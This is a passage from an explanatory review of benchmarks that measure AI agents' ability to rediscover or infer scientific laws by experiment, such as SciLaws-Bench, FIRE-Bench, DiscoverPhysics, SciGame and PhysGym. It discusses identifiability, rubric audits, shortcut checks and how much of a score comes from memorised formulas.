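| 1 | The complete hidden law |

An agent that recovered every published formula and none of the added terms would average 0.5. GPT-6 averaged 0.72, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 between 0.58 and 0.59, and the other eleven models between 0.33 and 0.52. In the Beer–Lambert problem, for example, the published law makes absorbance proportional to concentration, and the hidden variant adds a term containing a power of concentration. All fourteen models recovered the published part, but none recovered the full hidden law. Memory could explain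 why they recovered the published part, although in the designers' recall audit no model could reproduce the reference formula for 46 of the 118 problems.

SciLaws-Parallel takes its setting, input ranges and noise from real research, but a language model generates the hidden laws. The checks make each variant plausible for its field, though the extra term does not have to exist in nature.

### The Keeling curve in both settings

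The Keeling curve is the record of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which began in 1958. GPT-5.5 attempted it in both settings:

| | SciLaws-Real | SciLaws-Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Data at the start | Real measurements from Mauna Loa | None |
| Reference or target | A published formula with 12 constants, from the US agency NOAA | A hidden exponential law, A + B × exp(k(t − T₀)) |
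| Submission | A cubic trend plus three seasonal waves | A quadratic trend |
| Score | 0.78 for fit | 0.25 for structure |

With the real data, GPT-5.5 clearly beat the published formula. Its score of 0.78 means that its formula left about 44% as much error as the published one. The formula describes how the concentration changed but doesn't explain why it grew, and its cubic trend has no particular connection to burning fossil fuels. This doesn't affect the fit score, which depends only on the predictions.

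In the simulator, GPT-5.5 had to decide when to measure. Its first request was for 20 dates, with three measurements at each. Twelve of the dates were about a month apart in 1958 and early 1959, to catch any seasonal pattern, and the other eight ran from 1960 to 2025. After seven requests in all, it fitted an exponential trend with up to four seasonal waves, and a quadratic for comparison. It then submitted the quadratic:

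CO₂ = 369.4 + 1.880x + 0.01375x²

where x is the number of years since 2000. The hidden law was exponential, so the agent had already tried the right family and rejected it.

The two curves are hard to tell apart over this period. The quadratic rises by about 113 parts per million between 1958 and 2026. An exponential that matches it in 1958, 2000 and 2026 never differs from it by more than about 1.5 parts per million in between. The curves would separate in later decades, but the simulator moves any date outside the range of the data to the nearest limit. According to the prompt, the score would depend on the law's structure, not its predictions. A scientist given that instruction might have preferred the exponential, because emissions that grow by a steady percentage would produce one.

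The same model had the opposite result on optical dispersion. With the real data, its formula scored 0.21 for fit, well below the published reference. In the simulator, it took 158 measurements across 14 crystals, noticed that simpler formulas left errors at long wavelengths, and recovered the hidden law completely:

n² = A + B/(λ² − C) + Dλ²

where n is the refractive index and λ is the wavelength. Such reversals seem to be common. Models with a high average in one setting tend to have a high average in the other, with a correlation of 0.83. But for GPT-6, the correlation between the two scores on the same problem was only 0.06. Fitting a real dataset better than the literature and working out the structure of a law from experiments appear to be different skills, and an average over both would hide this.

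### Rediscovering a published finding

A designer can also use a paper's conclusion as the answer key without building a simulator. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ask agents to rediscover published findings about machine learning, most of them about how language models behave. The agents run real experiments on real models, which is practical because machine learning experiments need only computers. The answer is usually a set of statements about what happens rather than a formula.

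One task comes from the paper *Lost in the Middle*. Wang and colleagues represent each paper as a tree. The broad question is at the top, which for *Lost in the Middle* is whether language models use information equally well wherever it appears in a long input. Narrower questions are below it, and the individual experiments are at the bottom, each with its data, method and results. GPT-5 Pro, a language model, extracts the tree, and experts who checked the trees rated them highly.

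The designers pick an experiment behind one of the paper's main figures or tables and give the agent the question one level above it. For this paper, the agent has to find out how accuracy depends on the position of the relevant document among several others. It receives the scope of the study, such as the datasets, and the measure of success, but not the experimental design or the conclusion. The published answer is a U-shaped curve: accuracy is highest when the document is at the start or the end and lowest when it is in the middle. If the agent got the bottom level of the tree, it would only have to carry out an existing plan. Benchmarks that test replication, such as PaperBench, typically provide the whole paper.

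Wang and colleagues searched the 2024 and 2025 proceedings of three leading machine-learning conferences for suitable papers. A language model narrowed the results to about 50 papers that mainly analysed language models' behaviour, and two of the authors reviewed these by hand. Each paper had to have public data and models, core experiments that would run within 24 hours on modest hardware, and specific findings backed by a figure or table. The final set has 30 papers, a few of which appeared outside those conferences. Wang and colleagues later ran ten more tasks on computer vision and neural networks, and released another 60 papers for others to use. The time limit keeps the benchmark affordable but excludes research that needs large training runs or months of observation.

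For scoring, GPT-5.2 splits the agent's conclusion and the published finding into separate claims and compares them. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper, and recall is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The final score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent makes four claims and two of them match two of the paper's three claims, its precision is 50%, its recall is 67% and its F1 is 57%. An agent can't raise this score by listing every possible result, because the wrong claims lower its precision.

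The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Code with the Claude Sonnet 4 model, averaged 46.7 out of 100. Most of these runs date from August 2025, so they are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, but they do show which tasks are hard for reasons other than programming. On *Lost in the Middle*, where the experiment follows fairly directly from the question, the best score was 91.7. Another task is to test whether language models show racial bias when they make medical predictions. The original researchers removed every sign of race from the patients' notes, added back a single label for race, and compared the predictions. All four agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race. Two scored zero, and none scored above 34.2.

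A weakness of this design is that the agent's model may have read the paper. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent must still write working code, run it and draw a conclusion from the output. However, the score depends only on the claims in the conclusion, so an agent that remembered the finding could run a poor experiment and still report the right answer. Wang and colleagues also compared tasks published before and after each model's knowledge cutoff and found no consistent advantage for the older ones. This is mildly reassuring, but each group contained only one to eight tasks, too few to rule out a substantial effect.

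An agent could also lose marks for a valid discovery that isn't in the paper. Wang and colleagues sorted the claims that didn't match the published finding and found that 4.5% to 10.9% were plausible alternatives, depending on the agent. Most of the others contradicted it or were unrelated to the question.

A claim that contradicts the paper isn't always wrong, though. A simulator's hidden law is true by definition, but a finding about language models may hold only for the models in the original study. On their project page, Wang and colleagues note an exception in *Lost in the Middle*, where Claude made no errors at any position when asked to look up an exact match in a long list. Unless the task specifies which model to test, an agent could run a sound experiment on a model without the weakness, report a flat accuracy curve instead of a U-shaped one, and get no credit.

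## Checking that each task can be solved, and only by experiment

An agent can also lose marks when the answer key is correct, if no experiment it is allowed to run could reveal the answer. The opposite fault is a task that an agent can pass by guessing or by habit, such as always measuring at the two ends of the permitted range. A pass rate that includes such tasks means little, because careful agents can fail them and careless ones can pass. A designer can check for both faults before any model attempts the task.

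### Two laws with the same orbit

Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give a small example of a law that isn't identifiable from one kind of experiment, because a rival law produces exactly the same readings. An object moves around a fixed centre. Under one law, the pull towards the centre weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does. Under the other, the pull grows in proportion to the distance, as if a spring joined the object to the centre. In suitable units, the two accelerations are

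gravity-like: a = 1/r²

spring-like: a = r

At a distance of 1, both laws equal 1. An object launched sideways from there at a speed of 1 moves around the same circle at the same speed under either law. It never reaches a distance where the laws differ, so even an endless recording without noise could not show which law applied.

The experimenter can tell the two laws apart by instead releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2, where the acceleration is 0.25 under the gravity-like law and 2 under the spring-like one. After 0.4 units of time, the object is at a distance of about 1.98 under the gravity-like law and 1.84 under the spring-like one. If the readings have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, someone who judges from a single release will pick the wrong law about 25% of the time. With ten releases, the chance of error falls to about 1.5%, whereas ten recordings of the circular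 orbit would leave it at 50%.

Whether a law is identifiable therefore depends on the permitted experiments as well as on the law itself. In the failed oscillator run, the agent could have requested a longer measurement but didn't. If the benchmark had allowed only very short measurements, the same mistake would have been the designers' fault.

### The sensitivity matrix

With several unknown constants, it is hard to spot such ambiguities by eye. *LLM-IDEA*, by Surya Shetty and Ulisses Braga-Neto, uses a mechanical test that has a long history in control engineering and systems biology:

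1. Write down the law, choose values for its unknown constants, and choose a set of experiments.
2. Calculate the reading that the law predicts for each measurement.
3. Change one constant slightly and note how much each reading changes. These numbers form one column of a table called the sensitivity matrix. Do the same for the other constants.
4. Look for a combination of small changes that cancel out and leave every reading as it was.

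If such a combination exists, the data can't determine those constants separately. The rank of the matrix (its number of linearly independent columns) is then lower than the number of constants.

Shetty and Braga-Neto built a test world in which two bodies carry hidden charges s₁ and s₂, which affect the motion only through their product. When both charges equal 1, a small increase in s₁ changes every reading by exactly as much as the same increase in s₂, so the two columns of the matrix are identical. Raising one charge and lowering the other by the same small amount therefore has no effect, to a first approximation. Charges of 2 and 0.5 also produce exactly the same motion as charges of 1 and 1, so a fair answer key would not require the two individual values. From one such pair of bodies, an agent can determine only the product of the charges multiplied by the constant that sets the strength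 of the force, not the product alone.

Sometimes the changes nearly cancel, so the constants are identifiable in principle but the data barely constrain them. Shetty and Braga-Neto call a law practically non-identifiable when the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its strongest response to its weakest, exceeds 100 million.

So far, the test covers one set of experiments, but a benchmark designer needs to know about every experiment the rules permit. If the law has a formula, a program can leave the times, distances and starting positions as symbols and check whether the combined effect simplifies to zero for all of them. That is a proof, unless the chosen constants are an exceptional case where the first-order test misleads. Without a formula, the program can only sample many experiments and check each one, which gives evidence but not proof.

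A standard model from pharmacology shows why this wider check matters. When a patient swallows a drug, its concentration in the blood depends on the fraction of the dose absorbed divided by the volume through which the drug spreads. Blood samples determine this ratio, but not the fraction or the volume separately. Taking four times as many samples, or sampling for 72 hours instead of 24, doesn't change that. Giving the drug intravenously makes it possible to separate the two, because the whole dose enters the blood and the fraction is known to be 1.

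The test is local, meaning it examines only small changes around the chosen constants. In the same drug model, swapping the absorption and elimination rates and adjusting the absorbed fraction gives identical readings after an oral dose. The test misses this second solution because it is too far from the first.

A benchmark's scoring can also miss such ambiguities. If two laws agree on every permitted experiment, and the scorer's test cases are experiments of the same kind, both laws get the same prediction error. An agent that chooses the unintended law then loses marks only if a separate grader checks for the difference.

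### An audit of the DiscoverPhysics worlds

DiscoverPhysics has such a grader, the judge that compares each explanation with a rubric. Shetty and Braga-Neto audited the benchmark's eleven public worlds. They listed every claim a rubric requires for top marks and tested whether an agent could establish it.

Some claims concern a number, such as a screening length that must be right to within a factor of two. For these, they calculated the smallest uncertainty an unbiased estimate could have after sixteen rounds of experiments. Other claims are about which of two mechanisms is correct. For these, they fitted the rival mechanism to the true world's behaviour across 65 permitted experiments and checked whether the two differed by more than the noise in any of them.

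They then compared the verdicts with the public leaderboard, which gives averages over five runs for thirteen models. An entry counts as accurate if the model's average position error in a world was at most 0.1. The last column below shows how many accurate entries had an explanation score below the 0.9 required to pass.

| Verdict | Worlds | Accurate entries that failed on explanation |
|---|---|---|
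| No permitted experiment can settle one of the claims | Fractional, circle | 15 of 15 |
| The agent can settle every claim, but some only with experiments other than the default one | Gravity, Yukawa, extra dimension | 14 of 22 |
| The default experiment can settle every claim | Coulomb, oscillator, dark matter, ether, Hubble | 5 of 9 |
| Audit unfinished | Three species | 0 of 1 |

The fractional and circle worlds have the same fault. Their designers derived the force from a fractional Laplacian, a generalisation of the mathematical operator behind ordinary gravity. The force that results is

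F ∝ 1/r^(3 − 2α)

where α is the constant that defines the operator. For any fixed α, this is an ordinary power law. The rubric gives top marks to an agent that names the fractional operator and lower marks to one that describes a power law, although both descriptions predict the same motion in every experiment.

The rubric for the fractional world also contradicts the simulator. The simulator uses α = 0.5, which gives a 1/r² force that falls off faster than the 1/r force of the gravity world. The rubric describes a force that "decays more slowly" and displays a formula with α = 0.75. Wiemann and colleagues print a run in this world by Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese open-weight model, which submitted an inverse-square law. Its prediction error was 0.0005, far below the maximum allowed to pass. The judge gave the explanation 5 points out of 10 and objected that it missed the fractional operator and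 the slower decay, although the agent had described the simulated force correctly.

Shetty and Braga-Neto had predicted that accurate models would fail more often in the non-identifiable worlds than in the identifiable ones. Accurate entries failed in 15 of 15 cases in the non-identifiable worlds and 5 of 9 in the identifiable ones. The p-value is 0.012, meaning that if the four successes had fallen at random among these 24 entries, all four would have landed in the identifiable worlds only 1.2% of the time. The calculation treats the 15 failures as independent, but they come from just two worlds with the same fault, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. A solvable task can also produce the same pattern. In the extra-dimension world, all six accurate entries failed, although 5 of the 65 experiments could measure the size of the extra dimension well enough. The algebra is therefore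 better evidence of the fault than the count of failures.

Some of their other predictions failed. Of the nine worlds with a registered verdict and a finished audit, seven matched. They had expected the default experiment to be enough for gravity and Yukawa, but in both worlds it left a rival law that fitted equally well. They also predicted which worlds would have the lowest top scores, but the leaderboard scores did not support that ordering (p = 0.34). The dark matter world is one reason to expect a poor match between those predictions and the scores. It can be solved, because its default experiment can separate the number of hidden particles from the strength of the pull, but it is hard for current agents, and no model averaged more than 0.56 for explanation.

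The audit has gaps as well. Shetty and Braga-Neto had read the leaderboard before they registered their predictions, so only the verdicts were unknown to them. They didn't finish auditing the three-species world, because repeated computer failures left one of six rival explanations untested. They also left out the rival explanations in some rubrics that change over time, because they couldn't simulate them.

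### The highest pass rate an agent can reach

An agent that claims only what its evidence supports can't earn top marks for explanation in the fractional and circle worlds, so it should not pass either. Its highest possible pass rate on the public worlds is therefore 9 out of 11, or 82%. The audit did not cover the private worlds. If none of them has this fault, the highest possible rate on all 22 worlds is 20 out of 22, or 91%. If two of them have it, that rate falls to 18 out of 22, or 82%.

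Counting only the 20 worlds that may be passable makes little difference to current scores. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 of the 22 worlds at least once in five attempts, which is 50% of all the worlds and 55% of those 20. The difference would matter more for a much stronger agent. An agent that scored 91% might have solved everything that experiments could settle, in which case a reader would be wrong to attribute the missing 9% to a weakness in the agent.

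An agent can get past this ceiling by guessing. If it has seen that the force follows a power law and adds that a fractional Laplacian produces it, the judge may give full marks, even though the agent doesn't know that the added claim is true. Such guesses rarely seem to succeed. The best average explanation score of any model was 0.48 in the fractional world and 0.70 in the circle world, although an average of 0.70 over five runs could include a pass or two.

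A simple fix is to give full marks for either description of the force, provided that the exponent is right. Shetty and Braga-Neto recommend testing every rubric claim in this way before a benchmark is released. The test needs no language model, so it costs little compared with running the agents.

### Shutting out guesses and habits

Even when experiments can determine a task's answer, an agent may be able to solve it without reasoning about those experiments. Lorup built Openhagen Worlds to exclude such tasks. It has 27 families of puzzles and simulated laboratory problems, with a total of 178 difficulty levels. For each instance, a program draws a hidden fact, such as a faulty component in a circuit. The agent sees the complete scoring rule at every turn, including tolerances and anything that would end the run. Filters discard instances that the permitted experiments can't solve.

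Before a level enters the benchmark, scripted programs attempt 64 instances of it. They see only what an agent would see:

| Program | How it works | Required success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal solver | Tracks which hypotheses fit the readings, runs the experiment that best divides them, and answers when one remains | At least 75% |
| Best non-reasoning policy | Follows the most effective simple routine for that family, such as probing in a fixed order | At most 25% |
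| Shortcuts | Follow one specific habit each, such as measuring at both safety limits or submitting the answer to another instance | At most 35% each |

The ideal solver's success shows that the budget is large enough to find the answer. The rank of a sensitivity matrix can't show that, because it doesn't depend on the amount of noise. A law may be identifiable in principle, but identifying it may still take a thousand noisy measurements when the agent can make only ten.

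In one published example, the agent must determine which of three variables, humidity, pressure and turbidity, directly affect growth. It starts with 200 observations and may set up to four variables to chosen values. The agent isn't told that humidity affects pressure and pressure affects growth. An unseen factor also affects both humidity and growth, so an agent that ran a regression on the initial data would wrongly list humidity as a direct cause.

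The ideal solver first raises humidity from its average of 8.4 to 13.3. Pressure rises from 12.4 to 17.9, and growth from 21.9 to 28.6. In a second experiment, the solver sets pressure to 18.2 and growth reaches 29.4, so each unit of pressure adds about 1.3 to growth. If humidity acted only through pressure, growth in the first experiment should have been about 29.0, close to the measured 28.6. A direct effect would have shifted growth by about 3 more, because its coefficient must be at least 0.6 under the rules. After a third experiment shows that turbidity has little effect, the solver correctly answers "pressure". Across the three core levels of this family, the ideal solver succeeded on 94 to 100% of instances, the non-reasoning policy on none, and the best shortcut on at most 5%.

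These thresholds are sensible, but 64 instances don't measure a success rate very precisely. If a non-reasoning policy solves exactly 16 of them, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 37%. In a later check, the simple policy for one level about a swinging hinge solved 17 of 64 fresh instances, one more than the limit, after staying within it on both original sets.

Lorup acknowledges that the gate can stop only shortcuts that somebody has thought of and written down. It also does not cover every known shortcut. In some of the longer tasks, the agent must tune two control loops, one inside the other. A program that tunes the outer loop as if the inner one were perfect succeeds on 44 to 72% of instances, well above the limit for shortcuts. Lorup reports this result but does not use it to exclude the tasks, so a high score on them is weaker evidence of reasoning than a high score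 elsewhere in the suite.

This gate would be harder to copy in open-ended worlds. The ideal solver needs a list or a well-defined range of possible answers, which a puzzle about faulty components provides. Nobody can list every law that an agent might propose in DiscoverPhysics. A designer could still give a solver the true law and the rivals named in the rubric, and check that it can pick out the true law within sixteen rounds. Simple policies are easier to add, such as one that proposes a 1/r law for every world without looking at the results.

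### Choosing experiments or analysing them

Even a task that passes these checks may not require an agent to choose experiments well. Lorup tests this with a program that makes all the experiments it is allowed in a fixed order and then analyses the readings as well as the ideal solver would. If it succeeds, the order and choice of experiments hardly matter. If it fails while the ideal solver succeeds, the difficulty lies in choosing what to measure. The results for five families, across their core levels, are:

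| Family | What the agent must find | Ideal solver | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism discrimination | Which of four related mechanisms produces the data | 0.97–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Structure elucidation | The structure of a molecule, from its spectra | 0.97–1.00 | 0.64–0.91 |
| Heat inclusion | An object hidden in a heated plate | 0.92–0.95 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Knockout network | Pairs of parts whose joint removal stops a signal | 1.00 | 0.05–0.17 |
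| Rule induction | A hidden rule about sets of three numbers | 0.89–1.00 | 0.02–0.28 |

In mechanism discrimination, an agent could measure in almost any sensible order and still have the data it needs. A failure therefore suggests poor analysis, and a pass is weak evidence that the agent can design an experiment. Rule induction does test experimental design, because the agent can try only some of the 1,000 possible sets of numbers and has to pick ones that distinguish between the remaining rules.

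A low score for the fixed sequence doesn't always mean that an agent must adapt to its results. In the knockout network, the agent receives a map of the interactions and can solve the task by using the map to make a good enough plan before the first experiment. The fixed sequence fails because it ignores the map. A designer who wants to test adaptation could also run a program that plans every experiment in advance, and keep only the tasks that the program fails.

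DiscoverPhysics, by Wiemann and colleagues, has an optional mode in which the simulator draws the particles' starting conditions at random from a grid instead of letting the agent choose them. The agent still sees the resulting motion and proposes laws as usual, so the drop in its performance from the normal mode measures how much its own choices helped.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better with experiments they had chosen themselves than with randomly chosen ones. Claude's advantage from choosing its own experiments grew as Wiemann and colleagues raised the limit from two rounds to sixteen, and its pass rate and explanation score rose at every step. GPT-5.5 had a higher explanation score than Claude at two, four and eight rounds. After four rounds, GPT-5.5's pass rate and explanation score stopped improving significantly, but its prediction error kept falling. It seems to have used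 the later experiments mainly to refine a law it had already chosen. The open-weight models did about equally well with either kind of experiment.

The result for the open-weight models is ambiguous on its own, because an agent that can't analyse its data gains nothing from better data. Lorup's method avoids this by giving every set of readings to the same excellent analyst, though it doesn't show how a particular model chooses which readings to take. In DiscoverPhysics, the gains of the two strongest models show that good choices help, at least on average over the 22 worlds.

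The audit suggests that they should help most in the extra-dimension world, where the default experiment leaves an uncertainty of 1.19 in the size of the extra dimension, far above the 0.30 that the rubric allows. The best experiment that Shetty and Braga-Neto found reduces it to 0.026. A designer who adds a random mode to another benchmark should randomise the measurement times as well as the starting positions, because timing made the difference between the two Claude runs in the oscillator world.

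## Finding out how much of a score is memory

An agent that already knows a scientific law may solve a task without the careful experiments a newcomer would need. One problem in SciLaws-Bench concerns how the strength of gravity varies over the Earth's surface. GPT-5.5 submitted a formula that the Italian mathematician Carlo Somigliana published in 1929, and tied with the best published reference. An agent that had worked out the formula from the measurements would have received the same score.

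Readers often can't tell from the log of a run whether the agent remembered a formula or worked it out. An agent that remembers a formula still has to fit its constants to the data, so it runs code and compares errors much as an agent without the memory would. A benchmark designer can learn more by retesting the same model under conditions that make memory more or less useful and comparing the results.

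### Asking for the formula without the data

The simplest test is to ask for the answer before showing any data. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang and colleagues measured *cold recall*, or reproducing a published formula from only a description of its variables. For each of their 118 problems, they gave a model the name, units and typical range of every variable, without any measurements or the name of the source paper, and asked for the standard formula as a Python function.

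Each of the fourteen models made five attempts at each problem. A judge model compared every attempt with the best published formula. It ignored the values of constants and any algebraic rearrangement, but a different exponent or an extra term made it a mismatch. A model counted as having recalled a formula if at least three of its five attempts matched. On a sample of 135 attempts, the judge agreed with the majority of five human experts 89% of the time.

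All fourteen models recalled 11 of the formulas, including the Beer–Lambert law and the Gutenberg–Richter law, which relates the size of earthquakes to how often they occur. Of the rest, 61 were recalled by some models and 46 by none. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44%, and GPT-4o-mini the fewest, at 15%. Huang and colleagues ran the same test on the Feynman equations with ten OpenAI models, which on average recalled 59% of those equations and 28% of the SciLaws-Bench formulas.

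The two extreme groups of problems led to different results when agents attempted the benchmark itself:

| Average over the fourteen models | Formulas that every model recalled (11) | Formulas that no model recalled (46) |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the published formula on real data | 12% | 36% |
| Roughly matched the published formula on real data | 49% | 16% |
| Recovered the published form in the simulator | 92% | 61% |
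| Recovered the full altered law in the simulator | 12–13% | 12–13% |

Each hidden law in the simulator is a changed version of a published formula. Agents recovered the published part much more often when they could recall the formula, but recall made almost no difference to how often they recovered the whole law. One would expect this if memory supplies the published part and the agent has to find the rest by experiment. The differences between models were much larger. GPT-6 recovered 42% of the full laws overall and 39% of those based on formulas that no model recalled, while GPT-4o-mini recovered none.

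Knowing the published formula may even make it harder to find the rest of the law. When every model knew the formula, about one in seven runs that recovered the published form also recovered the whole law, compared with about one in five when no model knew it. An agent that sees a familiar formula fit fairly well may stop looking. However, the comparison includes only eleven familiar problems, and their added terms may have been harder to find.

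A formula that every model knows has usually worked well for scientists, so it leaves less room for improvement. The results on real data therefore don't show that memory holds agents back.

A model that fails to recall a formula without data may still have memorized it. The prompt asks for the most commonly cited form, so a model that has memorized several candidates writes down only one. In the task about how much carbon dioxide a solid takes up, no model recalled the reference formula. When GPT-5.5 attempted the task with data, its first program compared the standard Langmuir, Freundlich, Sips and Tóth formulas by name. It used the data to choose between these remembered formulas and submitted Tóth, which did slightly better than the reference.

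### Running the whole task without data

Cold recall shows what a model can remember, but not how much memory adds to its score. A designer can measure that contribution by having the agent attempt the actual task with no observations. *SciGame*, by Yusheng Zhao and colleagues, combines such runs with pairs of original and altered worlds.

The designers start with "scientific cards." Each card records a relation, its constants, its variables and units, the permitted range of inputs, and the conditions under which the relation holds. From each card they build two simulated worlds, one with the original relation and one with an altered version. Both worlds have the same controls and return the same kinds of readings. To confirm that the two are distinguishable, the designers tested each world's true formula on the other world's data, and it always failed.

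Twenty cards contain laws from the history of science, such as Ohm's law and Kepler's law of orbital periods. Another 24 come from 23 papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026. Zhao and colleagues chose papers whose journal publication and first preprint both came after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. GPT-6 Astra has the latest cutoff among their models, 30 April 2026. One language model extracts the relation from each paper, and another checks the card against the text.

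The agent attempts each world in three ways:

- With no data, it has only the task description and what it already knows.
- With fixed data, it receives a preset batch of observations, usually four, and can't ask for more.
- With its own experiments, it chooses what to measure and when to stop. Before each experiment, it must state at least two hypotheses and predict the reading under each.

The table shows pass rates on the twenty historical laws for five of the nine models. A pass here means that every prediction on the hidden test inputs was within a set tolerance, even if the formula was not exactly right. Each figure covers 60 runs.

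| Agent | Original law: no data | Original: four observations | Original: own experiments | Altered law: no data | Altered: four observations | Altered: own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 20% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 18% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 18% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50% | 100% | 75% | 0% | 15% | 35% |
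| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 52% | 87% | 48% | 0% | 17% | 7% |

GPT-6 Astra passed 57% of its runs on original laws without taking any measurements, so its perfect score with data is weak evidence that it can discover them. The 57% is probably an underestimate of how many of the laws it knew, because some worlds include constants that depend on the apparatus, such as the background count of a radiation detector, which no textbook could supply.

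Without data, the same agent passed 24% of its runs on the original laws from the 2026 papers. If the stated cutoff is accurate, its training data did not include those papers, so it presumably derived the relations from established theory and the task description. A pass without data can therefore come from deduction as well as memory, and neither requires experiments. None of the nine models found the exact formula for any of these laws without data.

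An agent is less likely to know the results of a recent paper than the type of law they follow. One of the 2026 papers reports the temperature at which davemaoite, a mineral deep in the Earth, changes its crystal structure. This temperature rises linearly with pressure, T = 533 + 2.4P, with T in kelvin and P in gigapascals. An agent whose training ended before publication can't have memorised the two constants from the paper, but it certainly knows to try a straight line.

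Runs without data also cost less, at $631 in total for the five OpenAI models, compared with $4,429 for the runs in which agents chose their own experiments.

### Does knowing the original law get in the way?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar laws become a burden when the world obeys an altered one. With four observations, the models found the exact formula in 18 to 67% of runs on the original historical laws, but never on the altered ones. (The text of the paper gives an average of 58.6% for the original laws, while the nine figures in its table average 52.4%.)

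Another explanation is that four observations don't determine the altered law. In the pendulum world, the agent sets the length L, the mass m and the release angle θ, and the simulator returns the period T. Under the original law, T is proportional to √L, and neither the mass nor the angle matters. The listed alterations make the period depend on the mass, add a further power of 1.2, and introduce an interaction between length and mass. Suppose the agent considers every law of the form

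T = c × Lᵃ × mᵇ × θᵈ

A law of this kind has four unknown numbers. Taking logarithms turns each observation into one linear equation, so four well-spread observations will always fit some such law exactly, with none left over to reveal the interaction. For the original law, the agent can make up for this because it remembers the exponents. Memory could therefore produce the whole difference by helping with the original law, without hurting performance on the altered one.

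The results with more data support this explanation for the strongest agents. GPT-6 Astra had the same memories each time, but it passed more often when it had more data. On the altered laws from the 2026 papers, its pass rate rose from 42% with four preset observations to 65% with eight. On the altered historical laws, it rose from 20% with four to 95% when the agent could experiment for as long as it wished. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did worse with its own experiments than with preset data on both the original and the altered laws, so its main difficulty seems to be designing experiments.

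A second version of each task tests the claim more directly. The agent receives both candidate laws, combined in one formula:

G = (1 − s) × original + s × altered

The hidden number s is 0 or 1. A single measurement at a point where the two laws differ is enough to determine it, so a shortage of data is no longer a likely explanation for failure. Without data, GPT-6 Astra gave the familiar law, which was a reasonable guess, and passed 98% of runs on original historical laws and none on altered ones. With four observations, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 passed every run of both kinds. Some weaker models still did worse on altered laws. DeepSeek-V4 Flash passed 97% of runs on original laws and 58% on altered ones, and GPT-5.6 Luna passed 95% and 45%.

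The strongest agents abandon a familiar law once the data contradict it. Familiar laws seem to mislead weaker agents, although these agents may also make more mistakes with the altered formulas, which are longer.

Results for exact formulas are harder to interpret. When GPT-6 Astra ran its own experiments, it found the exact formula in 63% of runs on the original historical laws and 2% on the altered ones. For the 2026 papers, where neither version should be familiar, the figures were 19% and 17%. This suggests that memory helps a lot with finding the exact form of a famous law. However, the historical alterations also make the laws more complicated, and Zhao and colleagues altered the two collections in different ways. Pairing each familiar law with an unfamiliar one of the same length would make it easier to isolate the effect of memory. NewtonBench's easy version of gravity, which changes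 only an exponent, comes close to this.

### Changing the description instead of the law

A designer can also keep the law and vary how much the agent is told about it. This avoids comparing two laws of different difficulty. In PhysGym, Chen and colleagues turned 97 physics problems into simulators and allowed up to 100 experiments on each. They ran every problem at four levels of information and counted how often three models from 2025 found the right equation:

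| What the agent sees | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem text, variable descriptions and names | 66% | 63% | 23% |
| Variable descriptions and names | 49% | 41% | 21% |
| Variable names only | 36% | 32% | 22% |
| Neutral labels, such as var_1 | 31% | 28% | 12% |

The fall from 66% to 31% can't be attributed to memory alone, because an agent with the full problem text can in theory derive the equation, as a student would in an exam. The successful runs fit this explanation. In those runs, o4-mini needed an average of seven experiments with the full text and twenty with neutral labels, perhaps because with the full text it was mostly confirming an equation it had already derived. For problems with ten or more variables, Gemini and o4-mini succeeded only when they had the full text.

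The last step in the table only replaces the names with neutral labels, which removes symbols such as m or v that can bring a particular formula to mind. Without the names, Gemini solved five fewer of the 97 problems, o4-mini four fewer and Claude nine fewer. Each success rate is a whole number of 97ths, which suggests a single run per problem, so a repeat could easily change these small differences by a few problems.

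Chance may also explain why the models solved some problems only when they had less information. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that the models don't use prior knowledge consistently. A description could also sometimes lead a model to the wrong formula, but distinguishing this from chance would require several runs per problem.

Hiding the names also removes knowledge that a scientist would properly use. Someone who knows that a variable is a mass won't waste experiments on negative values and will expect the units to balance. A low score with neutral labels may therefore underestimate how well an agent would do in a laboratory, where quantities usually have names.

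### Rearranging a known equation

*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) changes the form of familiar equations to try to make memory less useful. For 111 problems, it rearranges the 100 Feynman equations to solve for different variables, keeping the formulas no more complicated than the originals. Another 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. The rate of a chemical reaction, for instance, might include the standard term −kA², where A is a concentration, and an invented term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). The agent receives a table of data and can't run experiments.

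The results suggest that models had been reproducing the original equations from memory. On the originals, the error of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, whereas a real search would usually improve more gradually. The methods that Shojaee and colleagues tested also did better on the original equations than on rearranged ones of equal complexity. The best method found 31.5% of the rearranged equations, and the best model given no data found 7%.

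The selection of problems explains part of this pattern. Shojaee and colleagues discarded rearranged equations that a language model could solve without data. This filter lowers the no-data score by design, and it removes some of the easiest problems from the rearranged set but not from the original set.

Rearrangement probably offers much less protection against current models. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B, which are far weaker than the agents of late 2026. In the cold-recall test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-6 reproduced 76% of the original Feynman equations, which it could then rearrange. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026). A new score on the rearranged problems would be more informative alongside the same model's score when it is given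 no data.

### What altered laws leave open

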